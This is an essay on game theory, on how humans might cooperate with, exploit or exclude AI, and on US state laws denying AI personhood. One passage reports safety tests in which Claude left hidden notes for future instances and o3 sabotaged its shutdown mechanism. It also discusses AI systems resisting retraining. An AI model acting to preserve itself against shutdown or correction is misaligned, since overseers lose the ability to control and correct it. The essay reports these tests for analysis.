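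In *Cooperation*, Bowles and Gintis (2007) develop the objection for a game in which members of a group can each produce a benefit for the others at some loss to themselves. The only way to punish a member who doesn't contribute is to stop contributing, which hurts everyone in the group. Mistakes make this worse, especially in larger groups. If each member accidentally fails to contribute 5% of the time, at least one failure occurs in about 10% of rounds in a group of two and about 64% in a group of 20. In one of their simulations with a 4% error rate, fewer than half of the members contributed in groups of four and fewer than 20% in groups of six.

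Bowles and Gintis also complain that nobody has explained how people would find these equilibria. The strategies are complicated and there are countless sets of them, so people need some way to arrive at the same one. Bowles and Gintis suggest that societies have focal rules, known to everyone, that tell members which strategy to follow.

An embargo enforced by shunning avoids part of this objection, because shunning punishes the offender and leaves everyone else's cooperation intact. But it requires people to agree on who the offenders are. Bowles and Gintis point out that a justified refusal to help can look unjustified to someone who knows less. Someone who doesn't know that a neighbour broke the embargo may retaliate against a person who refuses to help that neighbour. Disagreements like this can spread until cooperation breaks down.

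*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) explains one source of the instability and offers a partial remedy. Suppose everyone in a population stops contributing as soon as one member of their group fails to contribute. Defectors can't invade, because they benefit for only one round before the others stop contributing. But when everybody contributes, more tolerant people behave exactly like strict ones and do equally well, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to survive.

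Occasional mistakes make strict and tolerant members behave differently. After a mistake, strict members stop contributing immediately, while a tolerant member contributes for another round and gets little back. Strict members therefore do better, and Choi and Huhh prove that the strict strategy becomes evolutionarily stable, meaning that any other strategy used by a small number of people does worse and dies out. The proof requires that mistakes are rare and that the game is very likely to continue.

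The drawback is that one mistake also ends cooperation. In Choi and Huhh's model, cooperation lasts 1/(1 − δ(1 − ε)ⁿ) rounds on average, where n is the size of the group, ε is the rate of mistakes and δ is the chance of another round. With δ = 0.9 and no mistakes, that is 10 rounds. In a group of 20 with mistakes 5% of the time, it is about 1.5. But Choi and Huhh also find conditions under which mistakes stabilise the more tolerant strategies, which can survive an occasional failure.

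An embargo has the same weakness. While nobody deals with AI, people who would punish a breach behave the same way as people who would let it pass, so willingness to punish could fade without anyone noticing. The first breach might then go unpunished. Punishing a few early breaches would keep the embargo stronger than a long period of perfect compliance would.

### Replies on behalf of the folk theorem

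Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, answers Gintis mostly on the evidence. He holds that social norms select the equilibrium, so people don't have to work out the strategies for themselves. He thinks people who cooperate in a one-off laboratory game are following a norm from outside the laboratory. Cooperation declines as they gain experience of the new game, and he cites two surveys of public goods experiments in which about 90% of subjects ended up contributing nothing.

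His best example comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game among the Orma of East Africa. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the local custom of collecting contributions for projects such as a school. The experiment didn't punish people for giving nothing, but under the custom the villagers themselves do, and Ensminger suggests that this is why people gave generously in the game.

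The example supports Binmore on villages but helps Gintis on larger groups, since Ensminger also reports that national and cross-regional harambee collections are corrupt. The philosopher Don Ross defends Binmore in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*, arguing that Gintis ignores the role of scale, which Binmore's account already includes. Seabright objects in *The evolution of fairness norms* that Binmore has to assume hunter-gatherers could watch one another reliably enough to enforce cooperation. What people can find out about one another matters far more in a society of millions.

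### What a large society has to know about its members

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) reviews the mathematics of this problem and explains that a large population is not in itself an obstacle to cooperation. If everyone sees everything, the patience that cooperation requires needn't rise with the number of players. Cooperation is harder in a large society because each person sees only a small part of what happens.

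Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky worked out how much information cooperation needs. In their model, each of N players' conduct is observable only with some noise, and the players receive K bits of information about one another's behaviour in each round. If (1 − δ)N/K is very large, then in every equilibrium the players behave almost as if there were no future. With patience unchanged, a society that doubles in size therefore needs about twice as much information to keep the same incentives.

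Collective punishment works much less well. If everyone shares the same rewards and penalties, one person's conduct rarely changes what the group gets. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective incentives work only if the discount factor δ approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the population grows, a condition Wolitzky considers implausible.

An older result seemed more encouraging. In the early 1990s, Michihiro Kandori showed that people can cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even if they meet in random pairs, don't know whom they are meeting and see only what happens to themselves. This works if everyone switches to defecting after meeting a single defection. Defection then spreads like an infection and eventually reaches whoever started it, so a patient person doesn't start it.

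Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation in a large anonymous population breaks down if each player has a small independent chance of being someone who always defects. If an ordinary player always defects, the population just seems to contain one more such person, which hardly changes how others behave. Ordinary players therefore lose almost nothing by defecting, and in every equilibrium the average payoff is close to that of universal defection, however patient the players are.

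Recognising one another helps only if the same two people meet often enough to punish each other without the community's help. When (1 − δ)N is large, each pair meets too rarely for that, and nearly everyone defects again. The same reasoning applies to an embargo on AI, although the theorems are about people who refuse to cooperate with other people. Some people will deal with AI whatever the penalty, so a society that abandoned cooperation after any breach would soon have no cooperation left. It has to identify and punish the individuals who broke the embargo, which requires records on everyone.

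Gossip can supply such records. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a folk theorem holds under fairly mild conditions if people who meet can first tell each other what they know about everyone else's standing. Bowles and Gintis are sceptical, because self-interested people have no particular reason to gossip honestly. Online ratings have run into this problem. Wolitzky describes how eBay sellers answered bad ratings with bad ratings of their own until 2008, when the company switched to a system in which only sellers receive ratings.

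People may also be unwilling to punish across social lines. Wolitzky discusses a study by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty of schools and wells in rural western Kenya. Schools in ethnically diverse areas had less funding, and their committees put less pressure on parents who were behind on fees. Miguel and Gugerty conclude that social sanctions work within ethnic groups but not between them. If that holds more widely, a close community could keep up an embargo on AI that humanity as a whole could not.

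Millions of strangers cooperate with the help of courts, credit records and ratings, even though these results count against cooperation among strangers in general. An embargo could use the same institutions. Breaches might even be easy to detect, since anyone who uses an AI system over the internet leaves a record with the company that runs it. But that company earns money from every breach, so it is unlikely to report them unless somebody can punish it too.

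### AI systems with no future to lose

The embargo calculation depends only on what humans stand to gain, so it applies whether AI is a player or a tool. Exploitation as a repeated-game bargain, however, requires a patient AI.

Many current AI systems, such as chatbots that forget each conversation and have no stake in the next one, have a δ of zero. They work because their developers trained them to and their owners run them, so humans don't have to leave them even the small share above their floor that a patient player would demand.

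Developers can also change what a system prefers. Suppose they retrain the AI in the harvest game so that helping raises its own payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1. It then does best by helping in every round, even if humans never help back. Humans get 3 a round and AI gets 1, which is also its new floor. This still fits the definition of exploitation, but it doesn't depend on threats, promises or patience.

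In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss memory and changing preferences as two of the ways AI agents may differ from human players. They also doubt that existing models are as consistent as economic theory requires. Some experiments have found that large language models choose as if they were maximising expected utility, but other work disputes that their preferences are stable.

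But Hadfield and Koh also report safety tests in which systems behaved as if they had something to lose. Anthropic's model Claude, anticipating that it would lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism. Behaviour in a contrived test is weak evidence of lasting goals. Still, if a system does protect its memory and its preferences, humans can no longer count on retraining it at will, and what it expects from later rounds again affects how it behaves now.

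### Programs that read each other's code

AI systems could also sustain cooperation, or exclusion, in a game played only once. Moshe Tennenholtz showed this in 2004 with games in which each player submits a program to act on its behalf. Each program receives the others' source code before it chooses an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

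The simplest example is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. In a single round of the harvest game, two CliqueBots help each other and get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets no help, and so gets at most 0. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently and that give each player at least its floor.

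CliqueBot excludes every program that isn't a copy of it, and doing so requires no monitoring or patience. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other even though both were built to cooperate.

One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove the other will, but it is hard to prove anything about a large neural network. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld instead proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other until one of the simulations happens to cooperate outright.

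In the harvest game, if an opponent raises its chance of helping by some amount, the program's chance of helping back rises by 1 − ε times that amount. Helping lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 and being helped raises it by 3, so helping is worthwhile when 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, or 1 − ε ≥ 1/3. The two farmers needed a δ of at least 1/3 for the same reason, though their incentive to help came from the next harvest rather than the chance of another simulation.

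Oesterheld's program has two problems when there are three or more players. If it simulates two opponents and each of those simulates two more, the number of simulations can grow without end. It also can't always identify which player to punish, because an opponent that defects in a simulation may be cheating or may be punishing a third player who cheated first.

Cooper and colleagues avoid both problems by having each program randomly draw a number of earlier rounds, simulate all the programs in those rounds, and respond to the whole simulated history. If the programs share a source of randomness, this yields a folk theorem for any number of players, covering all feasible payoffs strictly above the floors. Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

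One exception is games in which each player's action changes everyone's payoffs by fixed amounts, whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for those games even without shared randomness. The harvest game is one of them, so their programs could sustain equal cooperation there, but also exploitation with payoffs of 2.6 and 0.2.

The newer programs are less brittle because they treat any two programs that act alike in the same way, so they wouldn't reject a cooperator just because its code is written differently. They don't require a fair division, however. They also need something to run, and a human has no source code to submit. A human would have to take part through a program or a commitment that others can inspect.

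## Equilibria that protect those who contribute nothing

Every player discussed so far could help others, but some people cannot, including newborn babies, people in the last stages of dementia and some people with severe disabilities from birth. If people keep moral rules because they gain when others do the same, it is hard to see why they would keep a rule that protects someone who can never do anything for them. The same puzzle applies to an AI system that has nothing to offer humans.

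### The vulnerability objection

Theories of justice as mutual advantage hold that justice is a system of rules that people follow because everyone who follows them is better off. According to the vulnerability objection, these theories must be wrong because they imply that nobody owes justice to people who cannot add to the common gain.

Hume came close to raising the problem in a passage from his *Enquiries* that Sugden discusses in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (2019). Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel the effects of the creatures' resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not, and that the creatures could own nothing. Hume added that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas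 in this way, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

Gauthier accepted the implication. Sugden quotes him as writing that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Van Schoelandt (2022) notes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* that Gauthier also advised readers whose intuitions conflicted with the theory to trust the theory.

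Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes between being vulnerable because you can't produce anything others want and being vulnerable because you can't cause others any trouble. Hume's creatures are vulnerable in the second way, since they can't resist. They might work very well, but nobody would have to pay them.

Some philosophers doubt Hume's premise that justice needs a rough balance of power. In *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, Andreou (2017) argues that rules about who is entitled to what can benefit everyone even when power is very unequal. But this argument doesn't help people who have nothing to offer under any rules.

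### Vanderschraaf's reply

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that the objection depends on an extra assumption, which he calls the Contribution Requirement. Under this requirement, only people who can and do contribute to the gains from cooperation have a claim to any of them. He thinks a theory of mutual advantage can do without it.

He developed the argument further in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). According to Eriksson, the book gives four conditions that any such theory must meet: people's interests partly conflict, those who keep the rules do better than they would if nobody did, anyone who breaks the rules can expect to lose the benefits, and anyone who keeps them can expect to receive the benefits. These conditions cover people who keep the rules and people who break them, but a baby does neither, so they leave open whether the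 baby gets a share.

Vanderschraaf uses the Provider-Recipient game to show that it could. People meet in changing pairs over repeated rounds, without knowing which round will be the last. In each round, chance determines whether a person is a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient.

A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or reject it, which destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient can do neither, so the provider can keep everything without risk in that round.

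Players follow what Vanderschraaf calls the Humean strategy, which depends on who is innocent and who is guilty. A person becomes guilty by offering less than half to somebody innocent. The strategy then works as follows:

- a provider offers half of the good to an innocent recipient, active or not, and nothing to a guilty one;
- an active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

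Suppose a provider meets an innocent, inactive person and keeps the whole good instead of sharing it. The provider gains half of the good once, but in later rounds other providers give him nothing, and active recipients destroy whatever he produces. A patient provider therefore shares. The inactive person does nothing to bring this about, because other people make all the threats.

Someone who is inactive in every round never makes an offer, so they can never become guilty. Under the Humean strategy, they get half of the good whenever they meet an innocent provider, so the equilibrium protects people who will never contribute.

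Only one of the two punishments benefits the person who carries it out. A provider who gives a guilty person nothing keeps the whole good, but someone who rejects a guilty provider's offer gives up a share. The second punishment has the same weakness as Colin's threat in Aumann's example.

Ordinary people in the game also have a selfish reason to prefer this arrangement to one in which providers share only with active recipients. Everyone is inactive some of the time, so sharing works as insurance. Eriksson reports the case of a person who, when providing, meets only inactive recipients and so always has to give half away to somebody who couldn't have objected. Even that person does better under universal sharing if they are inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

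That figure follows if half of the good is worth √½, or about 0.71, times as much as the whole. This might be true of food, if the first helping matters most. Suppose the person is always a provider when active, and let z be the share of rounds in which they are inactive. With universal sharing, they get 0.71 in every round. Without it, they get 1 when active and 0 when inactive, an average of 1 − z. Sharing is better for them when 0.71 > 1 − z, so z must be above about 0.29.

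Sugden gives a simpler version based on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was ill, the others took up a collection. In his model, one randomly chosen worker falls ill in each round, and the rest contribute if that worker is in good standing. Workers lose their good standing by failing to contribute when they should, and get it back by contributing the next time.

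Sugden then adds a few people who also fall ill but can never contribute, and changes the rule so that they are always in good standing. If there aren't too many of them, the new rule is still an equilibrium.

### How much patience the aid requires

We can illustrate this with the harvest game, again using invented numbers. Suppose humans each gain 2 a round by helping one another, and each also gives up 1 a round to help somebody who can never give anything back. If anyone stops giving either kind of help, all cooperation ends for good.

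A human who follows the rule gets 2 − 1 = 1 in every round, worth 1/(1 − δ). Stopping only the aid gives 2 now and nothing later, which doesn't pay if δ is at least 1/2. But a human who is going to lose everybody's cooperation anyway does best by stopping all help at once, which gives 3 now and nothing later. The rule therefore holds if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 2/3

Without the aid, the threshold was 1/3. Helping the non-contributor requires more patience because it makes the relationship less valuable to the people in it, while the gain from walking out stays at 3. The non-contributor's patience doesn't matter because they have no decision to make.

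If the aid takes c from each human's payoff per round instead of 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 + c)/3. Humans with a δ of 0.9 could each give up to 1.7 of their payoff of 2 per round in aid, and the arrangement would still hold.

The number of people who need help therefore matters a great deal. If helping each of them lowers contributors' payoffs by a total of 1 a round, and ten contributors share that loss, then c is 0.1 and a δ of about 0.37 is enough. If there are two such people for every contributor, c is 2 and the aid uses up all the gains from cooperation, so no amount of patience can sustain it.

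The folk theorem allows this kind of equilibrium because it doesn't require players to have earned their payoffs. But if benefits don't depend on contribution, it is unclear who should receive them. Vanderschraaf thinks the real problem with basing justice on mutual advantage is that it may be too inclusive. He concluded that a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures.

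The word "might" is important in that conclusion because the same game also has equilibria in which providers give inactive people nothing. A rule could protect cattle, or only cattle with white faces, as long as people punished those who broke it.

### Whether a possible equilibrium is enough

Van Schoelandt separates three claims that critics make about mutual advantage: that it cannot protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee them protection, and that it probably won't protect them. One counterexample is enough to refute the first claim, and Vanderschraaf has provided one. Van Schoelandt concedes the second, so defenders of the theory must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. Whether the third is true depends on conditions that he thinks researchers should investigate, including those that make people vulnerable.

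In *The silver bullet* (2022), the philosopher Jeppe von Platz argues that a possibility proof does not answer the objection that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every relevant situation. He argues that Vanderschraaf's game establishes concern for the vulnerable only in some situations.

This seems right as a criticism of a theory of what justice is. If people with severe disabilities have a claim to help, they don't lose it when their neighbours settle on a different equilibrium. Van Schoelandt's reply that nobody can expect a guarantee makes the theory more modest, but doesn't explain why their claim to help would disappear. The criticism is weaker against the modest explanatory claim about which moral rules can last. The possibility of stable rules that protect non-contributors matters a lot for that explanation, even if nothing ensures that a society will adopt them.

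Eriksson's criticism is harder to dismiss because it concerns self-interest. She accepts that people who are sometimes inactive do better if everyone shares with inactive people than if nobody does. But they would do better still under a rule that covers everyone except the permanently inactive, because there would be fewer people to share with. It is usually easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled, so it is unclear why self-interested people would set up punishments that force them to share with this group.

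The aid calculation has the same problem. Contributors get 1 a round with the aid and would get 2 without it. No one can gain by stopping alone, but all would gain by agreeing to stop together. Such an agreement would break the aid arrangement just as a joint move would break neglect. The arrangement is therefore fragile among people who care only about their own payoffs, have no fear of needing the aid themselves, and can talk to one another.

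Whether the arrangement counts as mutually advantageous depends on what it is compared with. Contributors gain 1 a round compared with no cooperation, and lose 1 compared with cooperation that leaves out the aid. Vanderschraaf's conditions require only the comparison with no cooperation, but Eriksson thinks people choosing rules out of self-interest would compare the arrangement with cooperation that leaves out the aid.

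She also examines arguments that everyone contributes. Some philosophers argue that disability depends on circumstances. A person who can't walk may be able to work in a building with ramps but not in one with stairs. Others argue that severely disabled people contribute by trusting others, by loving those who care for them, or by obeying the law. Eriksson accepts that many people contribute more than others assume. But some will always need more from others than they give, and a purely self-interested society would build ramps only if the work the ramps made possible was worth more than they cost. Eriksson (2024) returned to the objection in a Swedish philosophy journal and concluded that none of the replies she reviewed resolves it.

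Eriksson does find the theory promising as an explanation of why people share. Early humans may have developed a general tendency to help the vulnerable because sharing usually benefited the person who shared. Working out and remembering who would recover and who never would may not have been worth the effort. If so, people help the permanently disabled out of a habit that benefits the helper on average. This is plausible, but she only suggests it and doesn't present evidence for it.

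### Sugden's defence of Hume

Sugden agrees with Eriksson that the relationship between contributors and non-contributors isn't mutually advantageous. He asks the reader to imagine mutual aid starting with an unspoken agreement between two self-interested people, as it might between Hume's farmers. Nobody would make such an agreement with someone who could never help.

But Sugden doesn't think this is a defect in Hume's theory, because Hume never expected justice to cover all moral obligations. Hume used "justice" in its customary sense, for the rules about property, its transfer by consent, and promises. He also thought that natural feelings of humanity give fathers a duty to care for their children, and the rich a duty to share some of what they don't need with people in want. Sugden suggests that Hume may have had the law in mind too, since British parishes at the time had to support the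 destitute out of local property taxes. On this reading, obligations of humanity can be as strict as obligations of justice, but they arise from different feelings.

Sugden also describes how a scheme for contributors could come to include others. Hume observed that people apply general rules beyond the cases that produced them, so "everyone who is not sick should contribute" could easily become "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". People may also think it inhumane to deny vital insurance to someone who fails the entry requirement through no fault of their own. Once the wider rule is in place, each person has an interest in following it, and breaking it provokes the same resentment as breaking any other rule.

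This account answers Eriksson's question about motive better than the Provider-Recipient game does. People don't have to be selfish when they decide whom a rule covers. Sympathy can lead them to include the vulnerable, and self-interest can then keep people following the rule when their sympathy weakens. But the protection of non-contributors then depends partly on sympathy, rather than on mutual advantage alone.

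### A lack of contribution and a lack of power

This debate is about humans and, in passing, other living creatures, so applying it to AI is an inference. If that inference is sound, an AI system that contributes nothing need not be excluded. Humans could treat refusing to help it as a breach of the rules they follow among themselves, and the aid calculation would apply unchanged with a δ of at least 2/3. The embargo in the previous section relied on the same kind of threat, but against people who dealt with AI.

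Such a rule would have less to support it than a rule protecting disabled people, and would have to depend mostly on sympathy. Any human might become ill or disabled, but no human will become an AI system, so aid to AI has no value as insurance. The habit Eriksson describes depends on it being too much trouble to work out who can contribute, but people can often tell an AI system from a human at a glance.

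A further difficulty is that people can easily copy software. If every copy had a claim to aid, recipients could soon outnumber contributors, and in the example, two recipients per human would use up the gains from cooperation. A workable rule would have to limit the number of copies or the aid each receives.

Being able to contribute doesn't guarantee inclusion either, since an exploited AI system helps in every round and gets little more than its floor. An AI system that can't withhold its work is in an even weaker position, much like that of Hume's creatures, no matter how valuable its work becomes to humans. How much it could gain from being able to refuse depends on its bargaining power.

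In *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf holds that communities are likely to restrict membership, and with it the benefits of justice, to humans, although his argument doesn't assume that all members of a society are human. He expects this restriction because of salience, meaning that some boundaries stand out to everyone more than others.

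## How focal points select an equilibrium

When a game has many equilibria, players can fail to cooperate even though all are willing. Suppose that in the harvest game humans expect exploitation, while AI expects equal cooperation. Humans plan to help in two rounds out of five, starting with two refusals, as long as AI helps every time. AI plans to help until humans refuse, and then never again.

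In the first round AI helps and humans don't, so humans get 3 and AI gets −1. AI then stops helping for good. Under the human plan that is a breach, so humans never help either. If both have a discount factor δ of 0.95, humans average 0.15 a round and AI averages −0.05. Each side followed its part of a different equilibrium, and both would have done better if they had followed the same plan, whichever one it was.

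A focal point is an equilibrium that players expect one another to choose because something makes it stand out. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The economist Roger Myerson illustrates it in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* with a group of strangers wearing name tags. Each writes down one person's name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person they named gets $200. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but the players may well all name the person wearing it, because each expects the others to.

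Focal points can only select among equilibria. If each player instead got $100 whenever anyone wrote that player's name, everyone would write their own name and the crown would make no difference. For the same reason, no focal point could get Hume's two farmers to help each other if they were going to meet only once.

### Who takes the twenty dollars

Myerson takes his main example from the economist Kaushik Basu, who asked why a visitor to a city pays the taxi driver after getting out. The driver might start a fight if she didn't. But he could make the same threat to a pedestrian who never rode in the taxi, and drivers don't usually do that.

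To make the two cases comparable, Myerson supposes that $20 has fallen on the ground between two people alone on the street. Each either claims it or leaves. If both claim it, they argue and nobody gets the money. In the table, each player loses 1 if they argue, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | −1, −1 | 20, 0 |
| **Player 1 leaves** | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

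In one equilibrium, player 1 claims and player 2 leaves. In another they swap roles, and in a third both act at random. If the argument can go on minute after minute, each player in the random equilibrium leaves with probability 1/21 each minute. Staying one more minute then wins 20 with probability 1/21 and loses 1 with probability 20/21, which averages zero, so each player is indifferent between staying and leaving. The argument lasts 9.76 minutes on average, long enough to use up everything the players could expect to win.

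The driver and the passenger avoid this because both think the money is rightfully the driver's, so he expects her to leave it and she expects him to claim it. A driver and a pedestrian who has dropped $20 face the same payoffs, but both think the money is the pedestrian's. Neither person has to care about justice for its own sake, as long as each expects the other to act on the same idea of it.

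An authority can also select an equilibrium. Myerson imagines an island where people meet in random pairs every day and play this game. The islanders could let an arbitrator decide who claims, toss a coin, or appoint a leader who announces the answers each morning. They could pick the leader by age, height or a chess tournament, because each islander does best by obeying whoever the others will obey.

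Players could also settle on a class system, in which the higher-class player always claims and the lower-class player always leaves with nothing. No one gains by being the only one to depart from it. If it is unclear at first which of two groups ranks higher, their members may keep claiming against each other until someone backs down and that person's whole group loses its standing.

If "humans claim, AI leaves" were the shared rule, AI would get 0, its floor in this game. Humans could not push it that low in the harvest game because it could withhold its work, which it cannot do here. The rule would hold without patience or punishment, and no human would be tempted to break it, since humans do better by claiming. So humans can exclude AI from things that already exist, such as land or money, much more easily than they can exploit its labour. The opposite rule, under which AI claims and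 humans leave, would be just as stable.

Myerson also shows why people may fight hard over a small breach of a boundary. Two neighbours pick fruit in a field, where an old fence marks whose bushes are whose. One bush has grown through the fence, and both claim it every day at a loss, because whoever gave it up would be expected to give up everything else too. Suppose you have five other bushes worth 20 a day each. Giving up the disputed bush saves you the daily loss, c, but from tomorrow you lose 100 a day. You keep quarrelling if 100δ ≥ c, so with a δ of 0.9 you would accept a daily loss of up to 90 over a single bush. People who see the line between humans and machines as such a fence could resist even a narrow legal power for AI, such as holding a bank account.

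### What could stand out in dealings with AI

The line between humans and everything else is the easiest to apply because it requires no records or judgement of ability, and almost everyone already knows it. For some people it also has religious authority. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored an Ohio bill on AI, has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), he told reporters that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. If ability doesn't matter, the line doesn't move as models become more capable, which makes it a good focal point.

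In other cases too, the line does not depend on what a being can do now. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states that have denied AI personhood have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. The line is much less useful online, where people often can't tell whether they are dealing with a human, so it works there only if somebody labels the machines.

Legal status stands out to people whose jobs involve it, such as judges, bank staff and company registrars. They already treat corporations as persons, so they distinguish being a person from being human. Legal status probably stands out less to someone who talks to a chatbot at home.

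Players tend to settle on equal division when they can see both sides' payoffs and regard their positions as similar. In the harvest game, 2 each is the only outcome that is both equal and efficient. But dividing equally requires knowing how many parties there are. If one AI system runs as a thousand copies, an equal share for each copy is very different from an equal share for each side, and nothing in the game determines which to use.

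Of these rules, only "Whoever reciprocates is a partner" makes an AI system's inclusion by humans depend on its conduct. This rule is likely to occur first to people who work with the same system for a long time and can see whether it returns their help. To apply it, everybody else would need a record of what the system did and some agreement on who cheated first.

In a variant of Myerson's game, with invented numbers, player 1 can spend 5 to make a prize worth 20 to player 2 instead of 4. If everyone expects player 2 to take the prize no matter what, player 1 spends nothing and player 2 gets 4. If everyone expects player 2 to take it only after paying a "just price", player 1 spends the 5 and there is a gain of 15 to share. Any price from 5 to 20 can be the just one, so either player may end up with the whole gain, and a rule that rewards contribution doesn't guarantee the contributor a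 share of it.

Binmore proposes fairness as the focal point. He thinks people evolved to settle on the arrangement they would agree to if they didn't know which role in it they would occupy. This works among people who can imagine being in one another's place. Whether it would select an equilibrium that includes AI depends on whether humans count "AI system" among the roles they might have had, and Binmore's theory doesn't determine that.

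### Law as a signal

A law can act as Myerson's arbitrator on a large scale. The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that laws change behaviour partly by making one outcome stand out, even where nobody expects the state to punish anyone. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast argue that law also helps people who punish wrongdoers without central direction. These people have to agree on what counts as wrong, and a public body that classifies acts lets them punish the same acts. Such a body would help with the disputes over justified refusals that worried Bowles and Gintis.

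There is some evidence that laws change expectations as well as reflecting them. Leibo and colleagues cite a study that compared US states, which legalised same-sex marriage at different times, and concluded that legalisation itself changed people's attitudes. But they also give the example of smoking in public, which became unacceptable largely through glares and complaints, well before governments banned it comprehensively.

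A law can also have effects beyond its text. In 1996 the US Congress prohibited the Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". Research on gun violence remained legal, but funding for it fell by 96%, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The agency depended on Congress for its budget, so fear of losing money may explain more of the decline than shared expectations do.

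### State laws that deny AI personhood

AI Frontiers counted four US states with laws against AI personhood as of 1 September 2026: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022.

Idaho's law came first, before ChatGPT was released, and AI was almost an afterthought in it. Public discussion at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It does not affect existing corporations. A later bill in Washington State listed AI with atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather. The Regulatory Review found the same list of 11 categories in bills from South Carolina and Missouri, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

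Newer bills are about AI itself. Tennessee's became law in April 2026 after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. It excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the Tennessee House Republicans' announcement of the bill, refers to robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and to attempts to run chatbots for public office.

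Ohio's House Bill 469 was still a bill in September. As introduced, it would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying, leading a business, owning property or bearing liability (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 to 2 in March 2026. Representative Cody Maynard, who supports the ban, argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

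The votes are lopsided, and *can ai be conscious in ohio*, a summary by researchers who examined all of these bills, found virtually no organised opposition to them. But voting for a ban doesn't always mean opposing AI as a partner. Many sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and someone could want that and still think AI systems deserve good treatment.

These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to prevent judges from later recognising AI as a person. None of the laws or bills that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in June 2026.

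The laws therefore fix only a narrow expectation. If $20 is lying between a human and an AI system in Idaho, both can predict that no court will treat it as the system's money. A human who promises an AI system something in return for its work can likewise expect that the system can't sue, which removes one way of enforcing inclusion.

But the laws don't forbid anyone from helping an AI system, and they don't set how humans and AI divide the gains from working together. Humans and AI in Boise could still follow the equal equilibrium of the harvest game, relying only on the threat to stop helping. The enacted bans also leave open whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is itself a legal person, though Ohio's bill would forbid that.

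### What people expect of machines and how they treat them

People who cooperate less with a machine than with a human may expect the machine not to cooperate, or they may be exploiting it even though they expect it to cooperate. Better information about the machine could correct a mistaken expectation, but it would not stop people from knowingly exploiting the machine.

The choice of game helps to tell these apart. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gets more by refusing to cooperate, so people who cooperate must have some further reason, such as guilt or a sense of fairness. In a stag hunt, the better choice depends on what a player expects the other to do. Two hunters catch a stag, worth 3 to each, if both hunt it. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 2 if the other hunts the stag, and 1 if both hunt hares. If p is the probability that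 the other hunts the stag, hunting the stag yields 3p on average and hunting a hare yields 1 + p, so the stag is the better choice when p is above 1/2.

This research starts with *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), in which Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or an AI partner. Participants expected AI partners to be about as cooperative as human ones, but were less willing to cooperate with them. This looks like the beginnings of exploitation, and telling people that the AI is trustworthy would not help, because they already thought it was.

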